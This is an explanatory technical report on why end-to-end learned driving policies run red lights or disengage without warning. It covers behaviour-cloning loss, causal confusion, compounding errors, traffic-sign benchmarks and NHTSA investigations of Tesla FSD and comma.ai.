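# End-to-end learned driving systems: why they break traffic rules or stop driving without warning, and how such failures are found and reduced

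## What an end-to-end driving policy is and who is responsible for driving

An end-to-end driving policy is a neural network, trained as a whole, that maps sensor input (usually camera images) to a planned path or directly to steering, braking and acceleration. Older, modular systems have separate parts for perception, prediction and planning, and engineers can write traffic rules into them by hand. Tesla, the London company Wayve, and comma.ai, which sells an add-on driving device for ordinary cars, all describe their products as end-to-end and have cars on public roads. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened one of its investigations of Tesla with *ODI Resume* (2025), which lists reports of cars that ran red lights or entered opposing lanes. Some owners complained that the car gave no warning of what it was about to do.

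The idea predates modern deep learning. ALVINN, an early neural network, turned road images into steering commands, and in 2016 PilotNet did the same with a larger network trained on human driving, as Guan, Liu and colleagues recount in their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) defined the approach as turning the whole pipeline into one learning task. Guan and colleagues now find the term "increasingly overloaded". Many current systems compute objects, lanes or free space on the way to a path, and count as end-to-end because all those parts are trained to improve the final driving. So a car whose system a company calls end-to-end may still use some hand-written rules.

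### One red light, two architectures

When a car with a modular driving system approaches a red light, the system starts with its map. *Category traffic light*, part of the documentation for the open-source driving stack Autoware, requires map-makers to link a stretch of lane to its lamps and to a stop line. *Traffic Light Perception*, part of the documentation for the Chinese company Baidu's Apollo stack, describes how the car uses such an entry. The software looks up the lamp's four corner points in the map and projects them into the camera image, which gives it a small box to search for the lamp.

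Modular stacks also contain plenty of learning, and some use it for the difficult task of matching each traffic light to the right lane. Google's *Traffic Light Mapping and Detection* recorded what each light controls in a map covering more than four thousand lights. *Which traffic light should you look at* instead trained a network to infer the match from map elements, with an accuracy of 96.03% to 98.85%, depending on the Chinese city.

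Autoware's *Behavior Velocity Planner* then adjusts the car's speed to traffic rules, which it loads as plug-ins. The traffic-light plug-in, described in Autoware's *Traffic Light*, uses the most reliable recognition result and sets a stop point if the light shows neither green nor the correct arrow. It ignores a stop signal that has lasted less than a set time, so that a flickering detection does not make the car repeatedly brake and release. The plug-in stops the car if it is moving slower than 2 metres per second, but at higher speeds it first checks whether the car can still stop.

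For that check, let $d$ be the distance to the stop line, $v$ the speed, $T$ the length of the yellow phase and $a$ the braking limit. Leaving out Autoware's limit on jerk (how abruptly the braking may change), the car can cross on yellow if $d \le vT$ and can stop if $d \ge v^2/2a$. At 20 metres per second, with a three-second yellow and braking of 3 m/s², the two distances are 60 and about 67 metres, so a car 64 metres out can do neither. Autoware calls this strip the dilemma zone. There, the planner relaxes the comfort limits and makes an emergency stop to obey the law. If the car could either cross or stop, it stops. To stop the car, the planner lowers the speed along the path and the controller brakes. People chose these rules and wrote them down where anyone can read them.

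According to the same document, if the system has never found a signal for the mapped traffic light, the module treats that as permission to go. A written rule therefore protects only as well as the perception system supplies the information it needs, a dependence Autoware acknowledges. This means a car's architecture can't be inferred from the fact that it ran a red light. *Uber and Wayve team up to launch driverless cars in London* (Ziady, 2026) notes that a CNN investigation found Waymo's robotaxis running red lights and driving into oncoming traffic, but such findings don't establish whether a learned planner, a missed traffic light or something else was at fault.

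At the same junction, an end-to-end policy takes in camera frames, turns them into internal features, and outputs a path and speed. *openpilot 0.9.0*, comma.ai's note on the release that introduced learned speed control, explains that the car drives at the speed the model predicts a human would drive, and humans stop at lights. The stop is a by-product of that prediction. The network may well contain something that responds reliably to red lamps, but nobody wrote it, so there is no line of code to consult about what the car does 64 metres out. To change that behaviour, an engineer has to change the training or add a check outside the network.

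There is an engineering case for giving up written rules. Guan and colleagues point out that when modules are optimised separately, a detector can improve in ways that hardly help the planner, and that each hand-off between modules discards sensor information. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software, makes a similar argument in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*: "The gradients flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs". Gradients are the correction signals that adjust a network during training. He says such a network can learn, for example, when to briefly enter an empty oncoming lane, a judgment that is awkward to write as a rule. Entering an oncoming lane in other circumstances is one of the manoeuvres that NHTSA is investigating.

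### Designs in between

Many systems mix the two approaches. Developers often train the network to output detected objects, lanes or depth alongside the path. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes these auxiliary tasks as a way to make a policy more interpretable and robust. It contrasts them with designs that map an image, some measurements and a navigation command directly to an action. Only some auxiliary outputs stay visible while the car drives, because the rest exist only in training.

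A driving system may display predictions that it doesn't use to drive. In openpilot, comma.ai's driving software, one network predicts lane lines, road edges and the car ahead, but according to *openpilot 0.11* those outputs only feed the screen, apart from a fallback for the car ahead. A correct display therefore doesn't prove that the policy used what it shows. Accounts of Tesla's version 15 differ on whether the same network drives the car and produces the display. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) relays Tesla's statement that the network that drives the car also generates the new on-screen view. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v15's 'Reality View' has one complaint* (2026) describes a separate display model of roughly 1 billion parameters, which shares image features with a 3-billion-parameter driving model. If the models are separate, the display could in principle be inconsistent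 with how the car drives.

Another compromise is to run hand-written checks on a learned planner's output. This works better when the network outputs a path than when it outputs pedal and steering commands, because software can test a path for collisions or for leaving the drivable area before the car follows it. The division between learned and hand-written parts also changes between releases. *openpilot 0.10* removed the hand-tuned optimiser that had shaped the model's predictions into a feasible trajectory. The change applied to steering generally, but to speed only in the optional Experimental mode. In the other mode, Chill, a classical policy still controlled how the car followed the one ahead.

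Vision-language-action models are networks pretrained on images and text, then trained to output driving actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) credits them with better interpretability and generalisation, but lists linking verbal reasoning to continuous control as an unsolved problem. Guan and colleagues identify a mismatch between explanation and action as a risk. For example, a model could output "the light is red" along with a path through the junction.

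### Learning from recorded drives and testing on them

The dominant way to train these policies is still to imitate recorded driving, and the basic form of this is behaviour cloning. Developers record what the sensors captured, $o_t$, and what the human driver did, $a_t$. They then adjust the network's weights $\theta$ so that its output matches the human's, for instance by minimising $\sum_t \lVert \pi_\theta(o_t) - a_t \rVert^2$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy. This sum has no term for traffic law, so a red light affects training only through what the recorded drivers did in front of one. The method's main attraction is that logs of ordinary driving are abundant. Its weakness, according to Guan and colleagues, is that a logged path is one driver's choice under one history, when other choices may have been just as safe. The main alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the policy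 tries actions and receives a reward. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes comma.ai's mixed method, which uses real driving data but trains the policy inside a simulator, where it encounters the results of its own outputs.

Recordings can also be used to test a policy. In an open-loop test, the policy receives recorded frames, and a program measures the distance between its planned path and the human's. If the policy plans to roll through a red light where the human waited, the next frame still shows the car at the line, so the test doesn't show what the error would have led to. The score can also mislead, because a path that ends two metres from the human's scores very well even if those two metres are beyond the stop line. In a closed-loop test, the policy drives in simulation or on a track, and its errors change what it sees next. This is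 closer to real driving, but it costs more and depends on how realistic the simulator is. *DriveE2E* (2025) combines the two approaches by simulating the view of the car under test while the other vehicles replay recorded tracks. This keeps the traffic realistic, but the other vehicles don't brake if the car runs a red light.

### Who watches the road and who responds

None of this determines who is responsible for driving. US documents use the automation levels of SAE International, an engineering standards body. The practical way to read these levels is to ask who must watch the road and who must respond when something goes wrong.

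At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and respond at all times. NHTSA says the driver "remains fully responsible at all times", including for compliance with traffic law. At Level 3, the system monitors the road under set conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over when prompted. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* describes Mercedes' Drive Pilot as the only Level 3 system on sale to consumers, authorised only on certain roadways in California and Nevada. At Level 4, the system monitors the road and responds within its permitted area and conditions, and it must bring the car to a safe stop without human help if something fails.

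Tesla classifies FSD as a Level 2 system, although the name stands for Full Self-Driving. The level depends more on how the driving is supervised than on the software. Elluswamy has said that Tesla would give customers the same software its robotaxis use as part of version 15, according to techAU's *Tesla FSD V15 is rolling out with new Reality View*. Customers must still supervise it. Wayve's cars in London, which have been on Uber since September 2026, carry a safety driver who monitors each journey and can brake or take control, according to Free Press Journal's *Wayve, Uber Launch London’s 1st Self-Driving Taxis With Human Safety Drivers* (2026).

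At Level 2 the driver is responsible for supervising the system, but this is hard in practice. In a silent failure the system stays engaged but drives wrongly without an alert, leaving the driver as the last safeguard. In an unannounced disengagement the system gives up all or part of the driving with no alert, or with one too late to act on, and the driver may not realise that they need to take over. NHTSA's investigators are therefore asking whether unexpected manoeuvres "forestall the driver's supervision", which is a separate question from who is to blame.

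### What makers have said about their architectures

Most of the evidence on what software drives these cars comes from the companies, in material that is partly marketing. Tesla announced version 15 in November 2026 as an upgrade to "every part of the end-to-end driving network". *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (Teslarati, 2026) includes release notes that suggest a less clear boundary between the network and other software. Navigation learns from the fleet's route preferences only for the start and end of a trip, with the rest of the trip to be added later. If a driver twice cancels the slowdown at a speed camera, the car saves the location and no longer slows there, which looks like ordinary hand-written code around the network.

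Wayve (2026) describes its "AV2.0" approach as based on end-to-end AI, and Wayve, Uber and Nissan use the same term in announcing a planned Tokyo pilot. By contrast, the documentation for version 2.0 of Apollo, a Chinese system, lists the classic modules.

| System | Architecture, as described | Since | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla FSD (Supervised) | End-to-end networks | Version 12; version 15 began rolling out in November 2026 | Undisclosed: official parameter counts (techAU) and the baseline for a claimed 25-fold safety gain (*Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US*) |
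| comma.ai openpilot | End-to-end training without lane lines or hand-coded features | 2021; learned planning replaced the optimiser in 0.10 (2025); 0.11 trained wholly in a learned simulator (*openpilot 0.11*) | A classical fallback for the car ahead remains |
| Wayve AI Driver | End-to-end, no reliance on high-definition maps or hand-coded rules (Free Press Journal) | "AV2.0"; public rides since September 2026 | The description is the company's own |
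| Baidu Apollo | Modular: perception, prediction, routing, planning, control (Apollo) | Version 2.0 | An old release, no guide to current Chinese products |
| Waymo | Research model EMMA turns camera images and text prompts into a plan (Guan and colleagues) | 2025 | Offline evidence only; the research does not establish what the robotaxis run |
| Ford BlueCruise | Hands-free highway assistance at Level 2 | Not established | The product category does not settle the architecture |

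What a crash shows about a driving policy depends on the software version and mode in use. In September 2026, TechRadar's *Comma's self-driving car kit faces federal probe* reported that NHTSA was investigating comma.ai's devices after five crashes, in some of which the car hit a stopped or slow vehicle in its lane. In openpilot 0.10's Chill mode, a learned detector identifies the car ahead and a classical policy follows it. In Experimental mode, the network plans the speed. A crash report that omits the mode can't show which of these systems failed. The Tesla file has a similar problem with versions, because it covers both "FSD (Beta)" and "FSD (Supervised)", and Tesla was already using the Beta label before version 12.

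### How to read US safety records

The least processed records are owner complaints, which are unverified accounts that drivers send to NHTSA. They can include incidents without a crash, such as a car running a red light. Under NHTSA's Standing General Order, companies must report certain crashes in which a driver-assistance or automated system was engaged at impact or shortly before it. These reports establish that the system was on, but not that it caused the crash, and the public often sees little of the detail. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, question how much anyone can learn from the redacted filings. Land Line counted 55 documents on the page of another Tesla investigation, nearly all of them either fully redacted or containing Tesla's requests for redaction.

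When reports build up, NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation can open a preliminary evaluation, which examines how widespread a problem is, how often it occurs and how dangerous it could be. The October 2025 evaluation of Tesla started from 58 incidents, 44 from complaints and 14 from crash and media reports. NHTSA warns that its counts for particular types of violation overlap, so adding them up would count some incidents more than once.

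An engineering analysis follows a preliminary evaluation and is more demanding. Land Line describes the move to this stage as a sign that the issue may be real and significant, and Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* says an engineering analysis is often the last step before a recall. Neither a preliminary evaluation nor an engineering analysis is a finding of defect, and NHTSA can close either without a recall.

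In a recall, the manufacturer notifies NHTSA of a safety defect or a violation of a federal standard and must offer a free remedy, which for driving software can be an over-the-air update. NHTSA can press for a recall and ultimately order one. If crashes continue after a recall, or the remedy looks too narrow, the agency can open a recall query to examine whether the remedy was adequate.

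## Why a policy trained on human driving does not reliably learn traffic law

Safety records can show that a car ran a red light while its driving system was on. Explaining why requires examining how the system was trained, especially the loss, which is the number that training is designed to minimize.

### What the loss measures

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to minimise a loss, the total distance between its actions and the demonstrator's, which has no term for traffic law. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) write this loss as $\sum_i \ell\big(\pi(o_i, c_i; \theta),\, a_i\big)$. The policy receives the sensor input $o_i$ and a navigation command $c_i$, such as "take the next left", and they leave open how $\ell$ measures the distance from the demonstrator's action $a_i$. If the demonstrator stopped one metre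 before the line, a policy gets the same penalty for stopping two metres further back as for stopping two metres further forward, over the line. A policy also gets a penalty for stopping at a stop sign if the demonstrator rolled through it.

This would be harmless if the policy copied a lawful driver perfectly. Real networks make errors, and an average hides where the errors fall. Take some invented numbers. A log holds one million frames, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are decisive: the light ahead is red and the driver has to start braking now. The loss is the squared error in acceleration, so if the human brakes at 3 m/s² and the policy holds its speed, that frame costs $3^2 = 9$. Policy A has an average squared error of 0.10 everywhere, including the decisive frames. Policy B follows ordinary driving a little more closely, at 0.09, but fails to brake in half of the decisive frames. Their average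 losses are

$$L_A = 0.100, \qquad L_B = 0.999 \times 0.09 + 0.001 \times (0.5 \times 9 + 0.5 \times 0.09) \approx 0.094$$

By this measure B is the better policy, although it misses half of the red lights. Squaring the errors actually favours safety here, because it gives large errors more weight. Codevilla and colleagues used the absolute error, which they say corresponds better to driving performance. With ordinary errors of about 0.3 m/s², missing half of the decisive frames would increase the absolute-error loss by 0.0015, or half a percent.

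Real driving logs have the same imbalance. In the human drives that Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) analyzed in *RedLight-VLA*, hard braking (3 m/s² or more) took up about 1.5% of frames and launches from rest about 2.8%, and only some of these events happened at traffic lights. The team trained a vision-language-action model on the drives. In its ordinary form, the model planned a path over the stop line in 7.3% of the red-light cases in which the human driver had stayed behind it.

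These errors must have some cause besides the rarity of the relevant frames, because most of the overshoots remained after Sudhakar and colleagues gave those frames more weight in training. They counted frames in which the car brakes or pulls away up to 15 times as much, and also trained the network to report the light's colour and the position of the stop line. With both changes, the overshoot rate fell to 6.8%, while false stops at green lights rose from 3.2% to 3.9%. The researchers give no uncertainty intervals, so a change of half a percentage point may be noise, and they didn't test the reweighting alone on these measures. The model's speed at the stop line did get closer to the human's, with the error falling from 0.816 to 0.712 m/s.

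### Demonstrators who break the law

The most obvious possible cause is that human drivers break the law themselves. If 70 drivers in 100 pass a stop sign on an empty street at 2 m/s and 30 stop completely (these numbers are also invented), the single prediction that minimizes squared error is the mean, 1.4 m/s, which is illegal. The prediction that minimizes absolute error is the median, 2 m/s. A network that assigns probabilities to a list of speeds and picks the most likely one also rolls through. Even if only one driver in ten rolled through at 2 m/s, the prediction that minimizes squared error would be 0.2 m/s, which is still not the complete stop the law requires.

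Tesla's rolling stops came from a function added to its software, although they look like a habit learned from human drivers. In January 2022 Tesla filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which covers 53,822 cars with the FSD Beta software. According to the filing, an October 2020 release introduced a function named "rolling stop", which let the car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph. The driver had to have enabled it in the settings, and the car had to be already below that speed as it approached the stop. The software also had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility had to be sufficient, and every road into the intersection had to have a limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition failed, the car made a full stop.

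That is a written rule, and people at Tesla decided to break the law with it. After two meetings with NHTSA, Tesla agreed to switch the function off by software update, which it announced to owners in *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*. The company reported no known collisions, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, said "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022). The function resembles a common human habit, but the recall filing doesn't show that Tesla measured the habit and copied it, because it gives no figure for how many human drivers stop fully.

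A year later, Fortune (2023) reported a recall of all 362,758 vehicles with FSD Beta, and NHTSA's examples of unsafe behaviour at intersections again included not coming to a complete stop. A habit learned from human drivers, a misjudged stop line or another hand-written function could each cause this, and the cause can't be identified from the symptom alone.

Training policies on a demonstrator that never breaks the law is a cleaner way to test how much the demonstrator's behavior matters. Codevilla and colleagues did this in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Their demonstrator was a program that had full information about the simulated town and always obeyed traffic rules. They trained policies on its drives and counted how often each one ran a red light on streets with no other traffic.

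| Policy | Town and weather seen in training | New town and weather |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier policy, never shown a stop at a red light | 83% | 82% |
| Small network, lawful demonstrations | 71% | 81% |
| Larger network, 10 hours of lawful demonstrations | 47% | 64% |
| Larger network, 100 hours of lawful demonstrations | 27% | 78% |

Lawful demonstrations clearly helped in the training town. But even there the best policy ran more than a quarter of the red lights, and in the new town it did almost as badly as a policy trained without any examples of stopping for them. Bad examples can't explain the best policy's failures, because its training data contained none. Low image resolution may have contributed, since the researchers shrank the camera image about fourfold, reducing a lamp 20 pixels wide to five. But the lamps were just as small in the training town, so resolution alone can't explain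 why the policy did worse in the new one. Whatever the policy relied on coincided with red lights in the training town and did so much less in the new town.

### Copying a symptom instead of the cause

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, explain how this can happen with an imagined pair of networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the windscreen and the dashboard, and the other sees the same picture with the dashboard masked. The dashboard has a lamp that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings the lamp predicts braking almost perfectly, so the first network learns to brake when the lamp is on. On the road, the lamp stays off until the network brakes, and the network doesn't brake until the lamp comes on. The second network has less information, but it has to use the pedestrian in front of the car, and it drives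 well.

At traffic lights, a policy can often predict what the human driver will do from cues other than the light. Suppose a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light while the car records ten frames a second. In 299 of those 300 frames, the correct prediction is that the car will still be stationary a moment later. The rule "if I am stationary, stay stationary" is therefore 99.7% accurate, even though it ignores the light. In a queue, the car ahead nearly always moves before the human does, so "go when the car ahead goes" also fits the recordings well. That rule fails when the car ahead crosses just before the light turns red.

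Ordinary testing on held-out recordings doesn't catch these shortcuts. De Haan and colleagues explain that recent events influence both what the camera sees now and what the driver does now, so any trace of those events in the input will correlate with the right action, whether or not it causes the action. The correlation holds in held-out recordings as well as in the training data because a human is driving in both. Once the policy drives, its own actions produce the trace, and the correlation can break.

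They tested this in five simple control tasks, including a car that must climb a hill, a hopping robot and the Atari game Pong. In one version, the policy also received the demonstrator's previous action (in the Atari games, a small symbol on the screen). In the control version, random noise replaced that information, or the picture was left unchanged. Both versions used the same networks and demonstrations, and all the policies reached nearly zero error on held-out data. When the policies had to act, those given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the control policies or never caught up. In Pong, the policy given the previous action had a lower held-out error but a worse score than the control policy.

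De Haan and colleagues reprint a driving experiment that Wang and colleagues ran in the video game GTA V. A policy that saw the car's own recent path predicted held-out human driving better than one that didn't, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. When it drove, however, it covered 145 units of distance and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 269 units and 3.4 collisions for the other policy. Results varied widely between runs, so the exact ratios mean little, but the policy that predicted better clearly drove worse. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) treats this special case, in which the policy repeats its previous action, as a widespread problem in its own right and calls it the copycat problem.

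Codevilla and colleagues found that a learned policy can get stuck after stopping, and named this the inertia problem. In the training data, a car stopped at a red light is nearly always still stopped in the next frame, so the policy links low speed with no throttle and has trouble pulling away. The researchers counted an episode as an inertia failure if the car stayed still, without any attempt to use the throttle, for at least the last eight seconds before time ran out. These failures became more common as they added training data. In the new town without traffic, 4% of episodes ran out of time for the policy trained on 10 hours of driving, and 42% for the one trained on 100 hours. The 100-hour policy also crossed 78% of the lights there on red. Because the same policy can both run red lights and get stuck, making it more cautious or bolder overall would only trade one failure for the other.

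The researchers reduced the problem by making the network also predict the car's speed from the image, which encourages it to learn visual cues such as free space and the state of the traffic light. Success in the new, empty town rose from 66% to 90%, though some cars still got stuck. Results also depended on the random seed. With the same data and settings, one training run produced a policy prone to rear-end collisions, and another produced one that often stopped for no good reason. Evidently, the recordings alone do not determine which regularities a network learns.

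It is unclear whether large models still have this weakness. Sudhakar and colleagues describe a policy that "stops well but cannot resume" as a recurring failure of cloned driving, but they attribute it to a different cause, the rarity of launches in the data. Codevilla and colleagues' result suggests that rarity is not the only explanation, because stalling got worse with ten times as much data from the same source, which contains about ten times as many launches. The *RedLight-VLA* model also receives 1.6 seconds of the car's own past motion, the kind of input that misled the older policies. Retraining the model without that input would show whether it relies on it, but the published comparisons don't include such a test.

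### Errors that compound

The shortcuts fail because the policy's own actions change what it sees next. This feedback can also magnify ordinary mistakes. Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the damage from these mistakes can grow with the square of the length of the drive.

Let a drive consist of $T$ decisions, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost when policy $\pi$ drives. Write $\pi^*$ for the human. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the cloned policy chooses a different action from the human, averaged over the situations in the human's own drives. Until the first disagreement, the car is exactly where the human would have taken it, so the error rate $\epsilon$ applies, and the chance of at least one disagreement during the whole drive is at most $T\epsilon$. After the first disagreement the car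 may be somewhere the recordings never went, and low error on the recordings guarantees nothing there. In the worst case every remaining decision has the full cost of 1, which adds at most $T$. Multiplying the two gives

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show what changes if the policy trains on the situations that it gets itself into. Their method, DAgger, lets the policy drive, asks the expert what the right action would have been at each point, adds the answers to the data and trains again. Now $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the policy's own situations. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the human takes over straight afterwards. Imagine a drive in which the policy makes the first few decisions and the human makes the rest.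 Giving the policy one more decision adds at most $u$, and only if it disagrees with the human at that point. Repeating this for all $T$ decisions gives

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

Suppose a policy makes ten decisions a second, with one disagreement in 10,000 and $u = 5$ (invented values again). For a one-minute drive, $T = 600$, so the first bound allows an extra cost of $600^2 \times 0.0001 = 36$, and the second allows 0.3. For ten minutes, the figures are 3,600 and 3. These are worst cases. Ross and colleagues note that a cloned policy does this badly on some problems, but a car that drifts slightly within its lane usually gets back to the middle.

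The second bound also depends on whether mistakes are reversible. If a human could recover within a few steps, $u$ is small, but if one wrong action can spoil the rest of the drive, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears. A car can correct a 20-centimetre drift to the left, but entering a junction on red is a violation whatever the car does afterwards. For traffic law, compounding errors therefore matter mostly on the approach. A policy that brakes slightly late is soon closer to the line and faster than any demonstrator was, and has to act in a situation for which it has no examples. Codevilla and colleagues tried to supply such examples by disturbing the demonstrator's steering and recording how it corrected the drift. A policy can learn from these recordings how to return to its lane, but little about what to do when it arrives at a red light too fast.

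The textbook contrast between the two bounds is too simple. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for assigning low probability to the expert's action. For $n$ recorded drives of $H$ steps, and a set $\Pi$ of policies available to training, the older analysis allows the clone to do worse than the expert by an amount that grows like $H^2 \log|\Pi| / n$. They reduce this bound to $H \log|\Pi| / n$, and show that without further assumptions, training on situations the policy itself gets into can't improve the bound. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the clone worse relative to the expert.

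Their result depends on two conditions that road traffic satisfies poorly. The expert must always do the same thing in the same situation, and the set $\Pi$ must contain a policy that behaves exactly like the expert. Human drivers differ, as the stop-sign example assumed, so they don't meet the first condition. For experts who vary, Foster and colleagues show that quadratic growth is in general unavoidable unless a condition similar to a small $u$ holds. The second condition fails when a network is given only a camera image, because it can't match a driver who also remembers the sign at the last corner. Cloning doesn't always lead to quadratic growth, but nobody can use the better bound to guarantee how a car will behave.

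In *RedLight-VLA*, Sudhakar and colleagues tested their model only open-loop, against recordings. The 6.8% overshoot rate therefore describes plans the model made from positions that human drivers had reached. It is unknown how often the model would overshoot from positions it reached by itself.

### Facts that the input does not contain

A driver who remembers a sign can distinguish situations that look identical to a network without that memory. The network has to treat them alike, even if the law requires different actions. Suppose that an input $o$ requires a stop in a share $p$ of the cases that produce it. Then even the best possible policy gets at least $\min(p, 1-p)$ of those cases wrong. More training recordings give a better estimate of $p$ but do not lower this minimum error rate.

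A network cannot reliably follow a rule that depends on information it lacks. For example, a sign may forbid left turns from seven to nine in the morning. If 15% of the recorded approaches fall within those hours and the network has no clock, its best option is to ignore the sign, and it will be wrong 15% of the time. Local law creates the same problem on a larger scale. Turning right on red is legal in most of the United States but generally illegal in New York City, and junctions in the two places can look exactly alike. The most common case is probably a row of traffic lights above several lanes, where the camera sees one red and one green and the network must work out which applies to its lane. NHTSA's file on Tesla includes repeated red-light failures at one intersection, which may come from matching lights to the wrong lanes but could have other causes.

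*TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent measurement of how much a missing fact harms a planner's performance. It uses automatic checks for 34 traffic signs and simulated scenes in which the sign makes a difference, for example by putting the shortest route behind a no-entry sign. A planner succeeds if it obeys the sign and reaches its destination. The standard planners succeeded in 2.9% to 9.0% of cases. PlanT-2, which learned by imitation, succeeded in 5.9%.

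Those figures are poor evidence against imitation in particular, because none of the standard planners had explicit access to the signs, and hand-written car-following models and planners trained by reinforcement learning did about equally badly. When Smirnova and colleagues gave PlanT-2 the signs as an extra input and trained it further on lawful drives, its success rate rose to 72.3%. To test whether it used the signs, they ran the trained planner again on 580 of the scenes, with each sign's identity removed but its post left in place. Compliance fell from 90.3% to 28.9%.

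This is the kind of intervention de Haan and colleagues recommend, since it changes one possible cause and leaves the rest of the scene alone. One exception was pedestrian crossings, where compliance stayed at 100% without the sign because the road markings and the pedestrians were enough of a cue.

The benchmark leaves out the hardest signs, such as those that apply only at certain times or to certain vehicles. It uses Russian rules, which don't all carry over to other countries. The researchers found equivalents for all 34 signs in Turkey, but for only 91% in Germany and 84% in France. The benchmark also gives planners the signs as clean data, whereas an end-to-end policy has to find them in a camera image.

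The obvious remedy is to add the missing fact to the input, which is sometimes routine. The loss above includes the navigation command $c_i$ because an image of a junction doesn't show which way the passenger wants to go. But each new input also gives the network another possible shortcut. Codevilla and colleagues gave their network the car's speed because it couldn't otherwise learn when to accelerate or brake, and this input caused the inertia problem.

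Having the relevant information is also not enough to make the network follow the law. In *RedLight-VLA*, the outputs trained to report the colour of the light agreed with the perception software 93.7% of the time, but the planned path still overshot the stop line in 6.8% of eligible cases. Sudhakar and colleagues point out that such agreement doesn't show that the path-planning part of the network uses the colour.

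### Whether more data solves the problem

Defenders of end-to-end driving reasonably argue that more varied data and pretraining can address many of these problems. Decisive frames may make up only 0.1% of a log, but a large fleet encounters many red lights, and developers can search its recordings for the frames they lack. Varied enough data should also train away shortcuts that work in one town but fail in the next. A model pretrained on images and text already has some representation of a red light, which a small network from 2019 had to learn from scratch.

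Codevilla and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that more of the same data does not help, but it is little guide to whether more varied data would. With ten times the training data, their model ran more red lights and stalled more often in the new town. All 100 hours of that data came from one small simulated town with 2.9 kilometres of road. The researchers blame a lack of variety, which is not a problem for a fleet that drives across a continent.

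The newer evidence on large models is too thin to justify the confidence on either side. When Sudhakar and colleagues varied the amount of training data, their improved model got better with more data, which supports the defenders. It also needed only about 70% of the data to match the ordinary model trained on all of it, both in red-light overshoots and in distance from the human path, so the choice of training objective made up for a good deal of data. However, it still made more false stops at green lights than the ordinary model. Their training set had roughly 1.65 million frames and their language model about 0.6 billion parameters, both modest, and a much larger system might behave differently. They also trained three other vision-language-action planners, SimLingo, ORION and Alpamayo-R1, on the same data. All three strayed further from the human path near traffic lights than the ordinary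 model did, but the comparison doesn't include their red-light rates.

*TrafficSignBench* provides the strongest support for targeted data. After training on fewer than 30,000 drives chosen for situations in which a sign matters, PlanT-2 went from near-total failure to obeying the sign in 96.6% of the full set of test scenes. It broke the rule in 3.4% of episodes, and in another 24.7% it obeyed the sign but didn't reach the destination. Compliance was lowest, at about 81%, at crosswalks and roundabouts, where the right action depends on what other people do.

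Smirnova and colleagues, however, generated those drives with planners rather than collecting them from human drivers. They added hand-written constraints, such as hard braking before a stop line, to eight existing planners and kept only the runs that passed the automatic check for the sign in question. They also gave extra weight to the moments when the sign mattered. The demonstrations therefore depended on traffic rules that people had already written into the constraints and checks.

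A fleet operator could similarly filter human drives for violations, which would deal with the rolling stops. Without such a filter, training on more recordings of drivers who roll through stop signs makes the policy copy the habit more exactly. The operator would have to add a clock, a location or a map to the input to handle local law and signs with time limits, because recording more drives would not reduce the minimum error.

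## Traffic violations recorded on public roads

A policy trained on human driving can learn to run a red light in several ways, but cars on the road may fail for other reasons. The main public record to check is PE25012, the investigation of Tesla's FSD that NHTSA opened on 7 October 2025. It covers every Tesla equipped with FSD (Supervised) or FSD (Beta), an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. The 58 incidents in the opening file include 14 crashes and 23 injuries, but no deaths.

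NHTSA writes that in a number of incidents, FSD's commands "induced vehicle behavior that violated traffic safety laws". This wording is firmer than one might expect at such an early stage. It attributes the manoeuvres to the system rather than the driver, but not specifically to the neural network or how Tesla trained it.

### What the 58 reports describe

NHTSA groups the reports by what the car allegedly did. The row of sums gives the total across the groups, and the last row gives the number of separate reports.

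| Alleged behaviour | Owner complaints | Crash reports from Tesla | Media reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering or failing to stay stopped on red, or misreading the signal | 18 | 6 | 1 | 25 |
| Entering opposing lanes or turning the wrong way into a road | 18 | 2 | 2 | 22 |
| Going straight from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| Sum of the groups | 42 | 12 | 4 | 58 |
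| Separate reports | 44 | 11 | 3 | 58 |

The groups add up to 58, the same as the number of reports, but this is a coincidence. The groups contain 12 crash reports, while NHTSA lists only 11 report numbers, so at least one crash is counted twice. At least one media report is also counted twice. The groups can include at most 42 of the 44 complaints, so at least two owners complained about something else.

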